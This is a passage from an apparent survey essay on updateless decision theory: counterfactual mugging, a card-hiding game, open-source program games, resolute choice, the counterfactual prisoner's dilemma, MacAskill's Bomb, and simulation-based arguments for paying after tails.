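Nesov objected instead to Slepnev's use of the word "acausal". He used "acausal control" to mean control of one possible world from another, and "ambient control" to mean control over how the agent's own world turns out. In his terms, the victim has ambient control over the bully, because they live in the same world and the victim controls the bully by being someone the bully expects to retaliate. Slepnev replied that he used "acausal" informally for any winning behaviour that CDT doesn't seem to recommend. Nesov admitted that he was mostly trying to standardise the terms.

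The contrast between the two kinds of control is useful, but it fits best before the bully moves. The victim's policy then helps decide whether the actual world contains an attack. Once the bully attacks, the peaceful outcome is counterfactual. If the bully never errs, he never attacks a victim who would fight, just as the perfect driver never brings someone who would refuse to pay into town. If he sometimes errs, a fighter who is attacked knows that deterrence has failed, and fighting would cost an extra $900 for the sake of a policy whose benefits lie in situations that did not arise. The victim is then in much the same position as an agent asked for $100 after the coin lands tails, except that the victim's policy did affect the chance of being attacked.

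The bully can also choose a policy. If he attacks everyone he meets, whatever he forecasts, a fighter is attacked as often as anyone else and is hurt more each time. The best response to such a bully is to give in, which gives a bully who foresees this response a reason to ignore his forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar tension between agents and predictors in general. A predictor that tells an agent its forecast can steer the agent by choosing among the forecasts that would come true, but the way the agent responds to forecasts determines which ones those are. The numbers above are based on the assumption that the bully adapts to the victim, which the story doesn't guarantee.

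### A card that Alice should hide

Scott Garrabrant devised a version of counterfactual mugging in which the other player offers no reward and makes no threat. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

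Bob does best to state the probability he actually believes. If he believes the card is high with probability b and states p, his expected loss is (1 − b)p² + b(1 − p)², which is lowest when p = b. Alice wants him to state as low a number as possible. They play only once, and Bob sits in another room where he can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

Suppose Alice's card is low. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if she would show a low card, then Bob can infer from her silence that her card is high. Assuming that Bob knows her policy, her losses are:

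| Alice's policy | Low card | High card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both cards | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show low, hide high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide low, show high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show both cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

The last three policies all reveal the card, so they give Alice the same expected loss. Policies that show a card only some of the time can't beat hiding both. Under any policy, the probabilities Bob states must average 1/2 over the two equally likely cards. The average of p² is therefore 1/4 plus the variance of p, which is zero only if Alice tells Bob nothing.

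Demski and Garrabrant call this game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. If Alice hides a low card, she loses 25 cents instead of nothing. The same policy saves her 75 cents when the card is high, because she then loses 25 cents instead of $1. The chance of a low card is one half under every policy, so her policy affects only how much she loses with each card. An updateless agent hides the low card. An agent that updates on seeing the card shows it, whether the agent follows EDT or CDT, so Bob always learns which card the agent holds.

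People face the same problem when they have nothing to hide. Someone who denies a rumour whenever it is false and declines to comment whenever it is true reveals that it is true by declining. To keep the secret when a rumour is true, they must also decline to comment when it is false, even though denying it would do them no harm.

Alice loses the 25 cents for nothing unless Bob's response to a hidden card depends on whether she is the kind of player who shows low cards. Suppose he states the same probability s whenever anyone hides a card. Hiding both cards then costs Alice s² on average, while showing the low one costs her only s²/2. Hiding both is better only if the probability Bob states for a player who shows low cards, when that player hides a card, is more than √2 times the probability he states for a player who always hides. If he states 0.5 for a player who always hides, he must state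 more than about 0.71 for one who shows low cards. If Bob knows only how people in general play this game, Alice has no reason to hide a low card.

Ordinary game theory predicts that Alice will show a low card. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Always hiding her card is not part of an equilibrium, because if Bob answers 1/2 when she shows nothing, she gains 25 cents by showing a low card. In every equilibrium she shows it and loses 50 cents on average. She can do better only if changing her policy also changes what Bob expects.

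Even in ordinary games, a player often can't choose the best move in one situation without considering other situations. *Counterintuitive Counterfactual Strategies* (2014) explains that a chess player can in principle find the best move by working back from the end of the game, but that this method fails in games with hidden information because "the sub-trees interact." In the post's example, an attacker learns whether there will be a storm and then approaches by land or by sea. The defender sees the approach but doesn't know about the storm. What the defender can infer from an approach by land therefore depends on what the attacker would have done in other weather.

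This interaction alone does not conflict with updating. In an equilibrium of such a game, each move a player makes is at least as good as any other, given what the player knows and the strategies the opponents actually use. A poker player who bluffs in equilibrium expects to do at least as well by bluffing with that hand as by folding it. Alice, by contrast, knows that staying silent will cost her 25 cents more than showing the card, and she is compensated only in the case where she holds the other card.

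### Programs that read each other

Alice's plan depends on Bob knowing her policy. In an open-source game, each player can read the other's policy. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines this as a game in which each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code as input and returns an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

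Such programs can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. FairBots search for proofs because two programs that simulated each other would run forever, since each simulation would contain another. If there is a proof that two FairBots both cooperate, both find it and cooperate. Their proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. The same theorem explains why the agent in an earlier example took $5 instead of $10.

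FairBots don't have to be copies of each other, so this avoids some of the trouble with near-twins. But the outcome depends on what a program tries to prove. RaifBot defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. By the same reasoning, two RaifBots prove that they will both defect, and so they do, even though RaifBot sounds more generous than FairBot. In both cases the proof brings about the outcome it predicts, and the programmer has to choose which outcome the program tries to prove.

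These programs respond to what the opponent does in the game they are both playing. A program can also respond to what its opponent would have done in a different game. *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) uses this to connect two games, only one of which will take place.

Alice and Bob each write a program, and then a fair coin selects the game. On heads, the programs play a prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each may put $100 into a machine that pays the other player $200. If both contribute, each gains $100, but if only one does, the contributor loses $100 and the other gains $200.

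If the first coin lands tails, the programs can read each other's code and must split $1,000. A second coin flip decides which of them proposes a division. The other can accept it or reject it, and if it rejects, both get nothing.

Alice writes a program that contributes on heads. On tails, it reads Bob's code to find out whether his program would have contributed. If so, it settles for an even split. If not, it demands $700. Assuming that Bob's program accepts the best terms it can get, his choice looks like this:

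| Bob's program | Heads: dilemma | Tails: split | Bob's expected gain | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would contribute | $100 | $500 | $300 | $300 |
| Would withhold | $200 | $300 | $250 | $300 |

Bob does better with a program that contributes, and Alice expects $300 either way. If both write programs like Alice's, neither can gain by switching to one that withholds.

Alice's demand must also work when Bob's program makes the proposal. Suppose Bob would withhold, and his program offers her $600 and keeps $400. If her program accepts with a probability slightly below 3/4, Bob expects slightly less than the $300 he would get by meeting her demand. Like the victim's threat to fight, this threat hurts the one who carries it out, since Alice gets nothing when her program turns down the $600. It works because Bob can expect his program to face it.

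The extra amount that Alice should demand depends on the chance p that the coin selects the dilemma. If Bob's program contributes, she expects 100p + 500(1 − p). If it withholds and she demands an extra x dollars in the split, she expects −100p + (500 + x)(1 − p). These are equal when

x = 200p/(1 − p)

With a fair coin, x is $200, as in the table. It grows with p because the dilemma becomes more likely and Alice has fewer chances to collect.

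StrivingForLegibility says Alice loses her leverage at p = 5/6, where x reaches $1,000, the whole sum. The threshold is correct, but for a different reason. Alice already gets $500 from an even split, so she can demand at most another $500, and x reaches $500 at p = 5/7. Above 5/7, she can no longer recover her full expected loss if Bob withholds. She can still deter him, because withholding gains him only $100 in the dilemma. He does better to contribute as long as 100p is less than 500(1 − p), which holds until p reaches 5/6.

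### What passes between the two games

Contributing on heads has the same structure as paying in counterfactual mugging. Given the fair coin and Alice's program, Bob's program gives up $100 on heads, and its readiness to do so is worth $200 on tails. That readiness does not affect the coin, so it controls only the utility of the tails situation. The game also involves the other kind of control, because Alice's demand makes withholding unprofitable and so makes Bob less likely to write a program that withholds.

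On tails, Alice's program receives a copy of Bob's code and can work out from it what his program would have done on heads. The copying is an ordinary causal process, and no signal travels from one branch to the other. StrivingForLegibility's post distinguishes this literal flow of information from strategic information, which is a player's ability to make one decision depend on another. In the strategic sense, the dilemma comes before the split, even though only one of the two games is ever played.

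A causal graph of the game would have an arrow from Bob's program to its act on heads, and another from the program to the copy that Alice's program reads on tails. No arrow would lead from the act on heads to Alice's demand. If Bob's program learned that the coin had landed heads and worked out its best act by intervening on that act, it would therefore count only the $100 cost of contributing. The $200 enters the calculation only if we intervene on the program itself.

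StrivingForLegibility concludes that a purely causal decision theory misses the connection. That is true of a program that recalculates its best act after the coin lands, but not of Bob when he writes the program. His choice of code physically causes what Alice's program will read, so if he is a causal decision theorist who expects to face Alice's program, he should write one that contributes and make sure it still does so if the coin lands heads. Bob doesn't need acausal reasoning if he can bind his program in advance, just as an agent doesn't need it if it can sign a contract before the predictor tosses the coin.

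In this game, strategic information goes only one way, because the programs can't read each other on heads. If they could read each other in both games, each game could depend on the other, and some of these loops would have no consistent solution. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives the example of ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. When it faces itself, a proof that it cooperates would make it defect, so a sound system contains no such proof. ContrarianBot therefore cooperates with itself but can't prove that it will.

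### Accuracy, shared odds and leverage

Source code is an unusually good basis for prediction. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found that equilibria could sustain more cooperation when programs knew more about each other. The coin game shows why. Suppose Alice's program judges Bob's correctly with probability q, and demands the extra $200 whenever it predicts that his would withhold. With a fair coin, Bob does better by contributing only if q is above 3/4. A less accurate program penalises contributors too often and withholders too rarely. Raising the penalty to $500 lowers the threshold to 3/5, which is still well above chance.

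The players also need similar probabilities. Alice sets her demand using her own estimate of p, but Bob evaluates it using his. If she thinks the coin is fair and he puts the dilemma's probability above 2/3, her extra $200 is too small to deter him. In the card game, suppose Alice considers the cards equally likely but Bob starts out 80% confident that hers is high. If she always hides her card, he states 0.8 and she loses 64 cents each time, whereas showing low cards would cost her an average of 50 cents. Hiding both cards was the better policy only because Bob's starting probability matched hers.

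An agent may have no earlier probabilities to use. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, but a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities over time. If Alice had never imagined such a game before she saw the low card, she can't look up what her earlier self would have wanted and has to reconstruct it when she already knows her card is low.

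Accurate prediction and agreed odds are not enough if a player has nothing the other wants. A bully who doesn't mind a fight has no reason to avoid fighters, however easily he recognises them. Alice has a similar problem when there is too little money to split. Suppose the players always play the dilemma first and then the splitting game. If they have less than $200 to split, an even share is less than $100, so Bob gains more by withholding than he would lose by giving up his whole share.

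Leverage also doesn't protect Alice if Bob writes a bad program. She may contribute, get nothing back, and then fail to reach a deal over the split. StrivingForLegibility recommends collateral, something both players value that Alice can take without Bob's agreement if he doesn't contribute. When the split follows the dilemma, collateral worth $100 to her covers the $100 she puts in. When a coin selects only one of the games, collateral she can seize only during the split doesn't help her on heads, because she loses $100 when Bob's program doesn't contribute and the split never takes place.

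## Why should an agent that has seen tails care about heads?

An agent in counterfactual mugging can accept that its policy determines what it would have received on heads. It can also accept that the policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss, and that it would have signed a contract to pay if offered one. Having seen tails, it can still ask why any of this gives it a reason to pay $100 now.

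### The case for paying

People who would pay argue that the agent has learned only how the coin landed, and nothing new about the rules, the predictor or its own preferences. Before the toss, it ranked paying above refusing, and that calculation already included the $100 loss on tails. Seeing tails doesn't reveal a mistake in the calculation, so they see no reason to reverse that ranking.

They also don't want to depend on commitment devices. An agent that needs a contract has to find a seller in time and pay for it out of the expected gain of $4,950. If the agent does what it would have bound itself to do without needing a contract, it keeps the whole expected gain, even in games nobody warned it about.

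A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* extends this to agents that can rewrite themselves. Suppose that today an agent can turn itself into one that will pay in tomorrow's mugging. Under ordinary expected utility theory, it should make the change. A theory that recommends refusing to pay therefore recommends its own replacement, and the commenter sees no point in studying theories that a self-modifying agent would soon drop. Abram Demski, who wrote the post, agrees that this kind of consistency is the main purpose of updateless reasoning. He is less sure that an agent can always achieve it, particularly if the agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as coins.

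The most direct argument is that updating on tails can be described as a change in the agent's values. Updating sets the probability of heads to zero, but an agent would behave in exactly the same way if it left the probability at one half and stopped caring what happened on heads. Defenders of paying think the second description is more revealing. The agent cared how it would fare on heads before it saw the coin, and they don't see why learning the result should end that concern.

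### The case for refusing

Chris Leong, a LessWrong contributor, described the objection to paying before he came to favour it. An agent that refuses to pay accepts that it would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. It says that this is irrelevant, because the coin landed tails and it knows that the $10,000 does not exist, and that repeating the point doesn't answer the objection.

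On this view, the calculation before the toss was correct for someone who did not know the result, but the agent now knows it. An insurer with perfect foresight, for example, might cover house fires without a contract. After a fire, it compensates only those owners who would have paid a premium at the end of a year without a fire. An owner whose house did not burn down receives the bill in December. This cover may have been an excellent bargain in January, but the owner never agreed to it and now gains nothing by paying. A defender of paying will answer, correctly, that owners who think like this had no cover all year.

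Wishing it had signed a contract does not change what the agent stands to lose after tails, as signing one would have. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes evaluating acts from evaluating agents, dispositions or sets of rules. The best disposition may lead to acts that are not best. Rule-consequentialism, for example, judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the rules. In counterfactual mugging, agents that pay average $4,950, but every act of paying loses $100, so someone who refuses after tails can say that a disposition to pay was the best one to have and that paying is still a mistake. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between evaluating agents and evaluating acts when they claim that FDT gets the most utility.

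### Binding and resolute choice

Philosophers were arguing about whether to keep commitments that leave an agent worse off well before Nesov posed his problem. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two meanings of "binding oneself". An agent may have an extra act available, such as signing a contract, that leads directly to the result of following a plan, or it may have extra willpower, so that it always carries out what it planned.

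One of his examples comes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking each piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all and ends with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

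Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve reasons correctly and merely lacks the ability to bind herself. Meacham generalises this into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. EDT's refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging then wouldn't count against it, since an EDT agent that could bind itself in advance would pay.

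He rejects the principle. An agent that can bind itself has more options, so it faces a different problem, and doing well there is no defence of a bad recommendation here. The excuse would work if no theory could do better without binding, but some can. His own example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. Let a comprehensive strategy CS assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its value is

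CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

where iu(wᵢ) is the utility the agent initially assigned to world wᵢ, and ic(wᵢ : CS) is its initial probability for that world on the supposition that it follows the strategy. The supposition can be evidential or causal. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem. In its evidential form, the theory tells the agent to pay after tails, although it never promised or planned anything. This is very close to Dai's updateless theory without the talk of programs.

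Meacham considers the objection that an agent should act on the probabilities it has now. He replies that if "should" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, the objection assumes the standard theory. Otherwise, we have to judge the theories by how plausible their recommendations are. This seems a fair defence against the charge of incoherence, but it supports stopping at a hundred pieces of apple better than it supports paying after tails. If Eve keeps eating, she is expelled, as she knew she would be. An agent that refuses after tails ends up $100 richer than if it had paid, and people disagree about whether that is a bad result.

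Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends keeping commitments, but adds a condition that makes a large difference here. He imagines two neighbouring farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The first needs help next week, and the second will help only if sincerely assured of help in return. Once he has been helped, the first farmer gains nothing by returning the favour, since he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. If he always does what is best for him from then on, he can't sincerely assure his neighbour, so he harvests alone. Gauthier argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all the effects of having it, including the options it opens up. He concludes that the farmer should be someone who returns the help, and should return it.

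Gauthier takes the same position on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy donor will pay someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day's illness. Gauthier would drink it, even though the money has or hasn't arrived by morning and drinking can't change that.

So far he sounds like an ally of those who pay after tails. But he does not think it rational to honour every commitment that was worth making. When the time comes, the agent must expect to do better by honouring the commitment than if it had never made one. Applied to this problem and some others, the test gives these results:

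| | If the agent honours the commitment | If it had never made one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer whose neighbour has helped | Shared work on both harvests | Harvests alone | Help |
| Toxin drinker who has the money | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Neither | Drink |
| Hitchhiker in town | Life, less $1,000 | Death in the desert | Pay |
| Victim attacked despite a policy of fighting | −$1,000 | −$100 | Give in |
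| Counterfactual mugging after tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

The last row applies even to an agent that decided to pay before the toss. Counterfactual mugging resembles the failed threat, because in both cases the commitment has already failed to benefit the agent. Gauthier admits that his result for threats is embarrassing, since he had defended deterrence elsewhere, and he returns to threats later in the essay. MacIntosh (2022) nonetheless summarises his position as the rule that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it, and so never rational to form such an intention. Read strictly, this rule stops the agent from intending to pay even before the toss, so the agent forgoes an expected $4,950.

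Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" also tells an agent to adopt a plan and stick to it. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) discusses Gauthier's earlier proposal that, under certain conditions, a rational agent will be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising its own utility. McClennen defends resoluteness on the grounds that coordinating one's choices over time saves resources that one values both when planning and when acting, so the later self has its own reason to follow the plan. After tails, it's hard to see what that reason would be, since the later self would only be paying for a gamble that the earlier self wanted.

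### A predictor that asks on heads and tails

Leong asked defenders of paying what was wrong with an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves, since he could find nothing inconsistent in such values. Slepnev replied that no argument that starts by assuming an agent doesn't care could persuade it to care. But perhaps such an agent does badly by its own standards. In 2019 he and Leong independently found a case that seems to show this. Leong called it the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

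A perfect predictor flips a fair coin and tells the agent the result. Whichever way the coin falls, the predictor asks for $100. It then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. There are four policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
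| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent on heads and the agent on tails are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent sees tails and treats what it would have done on heads as fixed. Paying then costs $100 and gains nothing, so it refuses. It would have refused on heads for the same reason, so it gets nothing however the coin falls. An agent that chooses a single policy for both outcomes gets $9,900 either way.

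Slepnev added that he couldn't think of a case with the opposite result, where an agent that ignores other branches is certain to do better. No such case can exist if the policy doesn't affect the coin and the predictor responds only to the policy. A policy that did better on both heads and tails would have a higher average, so the updateless agent would have chosen it.

A good reply to this seemingly strong argument for caring about the other branch is that a completely selfish agent, with no concern for its heads self, can also pay after tails. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the agent that pays receives the $10,000 itself, in its actual branch. When the predictor asks for $100, the agent doesn't yet know whether it will get the $10,000, which depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. If it reasons the same way in both cases, paying is good evidence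 that it will get the money. The problem then has the same structure as Newcomb's.

The link doesn't even have to be strong. Let p₁ be the probability that the agent would have paid on heads given that it pays on tails, and p₀ the probability that it would have paid on heads given that it refuses on tails. An EDT agent pays after tails if

10,000(p₁ − p₀) > 100

which holds when p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than 0.01. It can do this without ignoring the coin. In the original mugging, no correlation helps an agent that updates, because it already knows that it will not receive the reward.

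Leong conceded that paying in his case doesn't commit anyone to paying in the original. But many refusers rely on the principle that any fact an agent knows before it decides must hold in every alternative it considers, and he still thought his case refuted that. The principle causes a problem only if the agent also treats its two acts as independent, and the commenter who had raised the objection saw no reason to treat them that way. Two copies of an agent in a prisoner's dilemma should expect to act alike even if one is in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls, and seeing heads instead of tails seems no more relevant than wall colour.

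Leong came to agree, at least for an agent that knows it would act the same way in both cases. He suggested asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the two acts are no longer responses to the same request. This probably doesn't help much, because the agent's reasoning would be nearly the same at either price, and the EDT agent on tails now needs a difference between p₁ and p₀ of only 0.02. The case does count against an agent that treats its present act as having no bearing on the other one, as a CDT agent does when it considers only physical effects. That agent ends up with nothing when it could have had $9,900 in its own branch.

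### Policies that gain in every branch

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is all-upside in Demski's division, because paying on both results beats refusing on both, whichever way the coin lands. The original mugging is mixed-upside, because a policy of paying gains money on heads but loses it on tails. *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes mixed-upside improvements as "quite subjective", since they depend entirely on the agent's initial probabilities. Demski points out that a theory can produce all-upside improvements without mixed-upside ones, as an earlier proposal called asymptotic decision theory did, while choosing whole policies produces both. He thinks it plausible that an agent should have two mechanisms, one that gives firm guarantees in all-upside cases and one that accepts some compromise in mixed-upside cases.

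This offers the refuser a middle position, which is to depart from ordinary updating only when the new policy does at least as well in every branch and better in some. Leong thought such intermediate positions were unprincipled. That seems too harsh, since the rule is a version of dominance, but the rule is fragile. If the hitchhiker's driver is right only 99% of the time, paying her is a gamble, so an agent that follows the rule strictly would refuse to pay and usually die in the desert.

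Betting can also move a problem from one side of the division to the other, as Slepnev showed. Suppose that before the mugging, agents can bet on the coin at even odds. A refuser makes some bet that brings it X dollars on heads and −X on tails, where X may be zero. A payer can arrange its own bet to bring X − 5,050 on heads and 5,050 − X on tails. Including the mugging, the payer then has:

- on heads, 10,000 + X − 5,050 = X + 4,950;
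- on tails, −100 + 5,050 − X = −X + 4,950.

It is $4,950 ahead of the refuser in both branches. The bet has spread the gain from heads evenly over heads and tails.

Leong replied that in counterfactual mugging the agent hears about the game only after the toss, and that an agent with enough warning to bet could have committed itself instead. He is right that the betting argument gives an agent taken by surprise no new reason to pay. Even an agent that has made the bet is $100 better off after tails if it collects its winnings and refuses the predictor. But the betting argument makes it harder to treat the division between mixed-upside and all-upside problems as fundamental, since access to a bookmaker can turn the first kind into the second.

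### Caring less about the other branch

Wei Dai considered agents that care about the other branch, but less than about their own. In his example, the predictor still asks for $100 on tails but pays only $101 on heads. A fully updateless agent pays, since paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = $0.50. Many people who would pay when the prize was $10,000 would probably refuse here.

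Let w be the weight the agent gives to what it receives on heads after it has seen tails, compared with a weight of 1 for tails. If the reward is R dollars, it pays when 0.5wR is greater than 0.5 × 100, which means that w must exceed 100/R:

| Reward on heads | Ex ante value of paying | Weight needed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,950 | Above 0.01 |
| $200 | $50 | Above 0.5 |
| $101 | $0.50 | Above about 0.99 |

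A refuser has weight w = 0, and a fully updateless agent has w = 1. An agent with w between 0.01 and 0.99 will pay in the original problem but not in Dai's version.

Dai was drawn to this because he found full updatelessness hard to combine with selfishness. A selfish agent cares about the particular person it is, and it learns partly from observations which person that is. If it chooses as though it had observed nothing, it has to care about all its possible selves. Dai therefore also suggested a utility function with an unselfish part that stays updateless and a selfish part that changes as the agent makes observations. After seeing tails, such an agent might pay $100 if the predictor would have given $10,000 to a hospital on heads, but refuse if the money would have gone to the agent itself. It would still care about the patients in a situation it knows did not arise, but not about its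 own gains there.

Partial concern reduces the loss from refusing but doesn't remove it. An agent with w = 0.5 refuses whenever the reward is below $200, although before the toss it would have chosen to pay for any reward above $100. It can lose up to $50 of ex ante value, so it would still sometimes buy a commitment device. The agent also needs some way to set its weight. A reader of Leong's post suggested weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step back along the tree of past events, but that factor must still be chosen.

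### Bomb

MacAskill tests the same concern with much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if she forecast that the agent would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and she left a note saying that she forecast "right" and so planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so its reputation doesn't matter.

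CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for the right box. FDT recommends the left. To see why, suppose the predictor forecast what the agent would do on reading that there is a bomb, and that the agent takes the left box if there is none:

| Policy on reading that there is a bomb | Forecast correct | Forecast wrong (probability 10⁻²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | No bomb, loses nothing | Burns to death |
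| Take the right box | Loses $100 | No bomb, loses nothing |

Let D be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad for the agent as dying. By the initial probabilities, taking the left box is the better policy whenever D is below about 10²⁶. An agent that keeps to that policy will knowingly set off the bomb in the one case in a trillion trillion where the forecast was wrong.

MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. Nobody can be quite certain of these things, but he says a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. The principle also rules out paying after tails, paying the driver once in town, and leaving a visible $1,000 in transparent Newcomb.

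In Bomb, unlike in counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy has an enormous effect on whether it ever reads the note. But once it has read the note, all the benefits of taking the left box lie in situations that did not arise. Even slight concern for those situations can be enough to make the agent take the left box. With weight w on them, it does so if D is below about w × 10²⁶. If it values its life at a billion dollars, any weight above 10⁻¹⁷ is enough. Someone who would pay after tails but wouldn't burn therefore needs a reason other than partial concern to treat the cases differently.

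Defenders of FDT reply that Guaranteed Payoffs assumes what is in dispute. The principle evaluates an act within a known situation, while they evaluate policies across all the situations the agent might have faced. By their standard, people who take the right box do badly because they lose $100 almost every time. This shows that the principle isn't neutral, but it doesn't make choosing to burn to death seem any more reasonable, and MacAskill can say that the example is why he accepts the principle.

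Another reply gives an example where the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs seems to go wrong. A reliable predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. If the agent loses, it can pay or back out. If it wins, the predictor pays only if the predictor forecast that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out when it loses, so it never collects when it wins. An agent that pays when it loses gains an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 per bet. Most people would think it sensible to pay, perhaps partly because the agent agreed to the bet, unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging.

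Bomb may horrify readers partly because they doubt the story. Suppose the agent starts with a probability f that the predictor is a fraud who plants bombs at random in half of all cases and writes the same note whenever she plants one. The policy of taking the left box then kills the agent with an additional probability of f/2, so it is better only if D, the dollar value the agent places on its life, is below about 200/f. If f is one in a million, that is $200 million. An updateless agent that values its life more highly takes the right box, without updating on the note. MacAskill's problem rules out this doubt by stipulation, but a reader imagining the scene may still have it.

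*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps FDT's recommendations, including in a variant of Bomb, but attributes them to something like cooperation with one's past self rather than to a decision theory. On this view, a person can grant that refusing to pay after tails is better for their present self, and still hand over the $100 because an earlier self would have wanted it. But an agent that feels no such loyalty makes no reasoning mistake by refusing, and one that does feel it must still decide, in the Bomb variant, whether to be burned alive to save its past self $100.

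## Could the agent be inside the prediction, or the other branch be real?

Someone who refuses to pay after tails argues that the $10,000 does not exist. Under either of two proposals, though, paying would benefit somebody who exists. The first is that the agent may be a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast, so handing over the $100 causes the predictor to pay a real person $10,000. The second is that the coin also landed heads, in another branch of reality that is as real as the agent's own.

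### An agent that may be the forecast

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem must have a simulation of the agent so detailed that it amounts to a second copy. People can base their choice on anything they like, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so the predictor must know almost everything about them. The copy seems to see the same boxes and thinks the same thoughts, so while the agent deliberates, it can't tell which of the two it is.

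If the agent is real, taking one box instead of two costs it $1,000. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. Suppose the agent's credence, or degree of belief, is one half for each. Then by CDT's reckoning one-boxing is better by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

A causal decision theorist can therefore justify taking one box using only ordinary causation. The dominance argument for two-boxing no longer applies, because taking both boxes is better only if the agent is real.

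With a perfect predictor, one-boxers end up $999,000 richer than two-boxers, which is twice this figure. The statistician Radford Neal explains in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that the difference arises because two copies make the choice, and each counts only what its own choice causes. An FDT agent counts the full $999,000 because it treats a single decision as fixing both the act and the forecast.

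Neal had already proposed the simulation argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He uses it to answer the argument from better-informed advice, in which the adviser is a friend who can see into the opaque box. If the agent is a simulation, the friend may not be there, and Neal thinks a friend who is there and understands the problem would recommend taking only one box. He also finds it odd that Lewis described a replica of the agent as an ideal means of prediction without asking how the agent could know it wasn't the replica.

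### The same argument after tails

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor has to find out what the agent would do after tails, so it must show the simulation a coin that landed tails. Suppose it runs the simulation only when the real coin lands heads, since it needs the forecast only then. One copy hears the request in either case: the real agent on tails and the simulation on heads. With a credence of one half in each, paying is worth

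0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

which equals the ex ante value of paying.

If the predictor runs the simulation before every toss, an agent that hears the request could be in one of three positions. It might be a simulation before the real coin lands heads, in which case paying brings $10,000. It might be a simulation before the real coin lands tails, in which case its answer has no effect. Or it might be the real agent, which loses $100 by paying. If each position has a probability of one third, paying is worth $3,300 per request. This is lower than the expected gain of $4,950 per toss because each toss produces an average of 1.5 requests.

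The exact credence hardly matters, because an agent should pay if it gives a credence above 1/101, or about 1%, to being the simulation whose answer determines the reward, and the rest to being the real agent.

This argument gives a reason to pay, but it changes the problem. The agent was supposed to know that the coin landed tails, but now it suspects that the coin landed heads and that the predictor is showing it a false result. Nesov's predictor is honest, but a predictor that simulates the agent's response must tell the simulation something untrue. Someone can accept this argument and pay when they might be simulated, but still refuse when they are sure they are not, because they won't pay for the sake of a situation they know is not actual.

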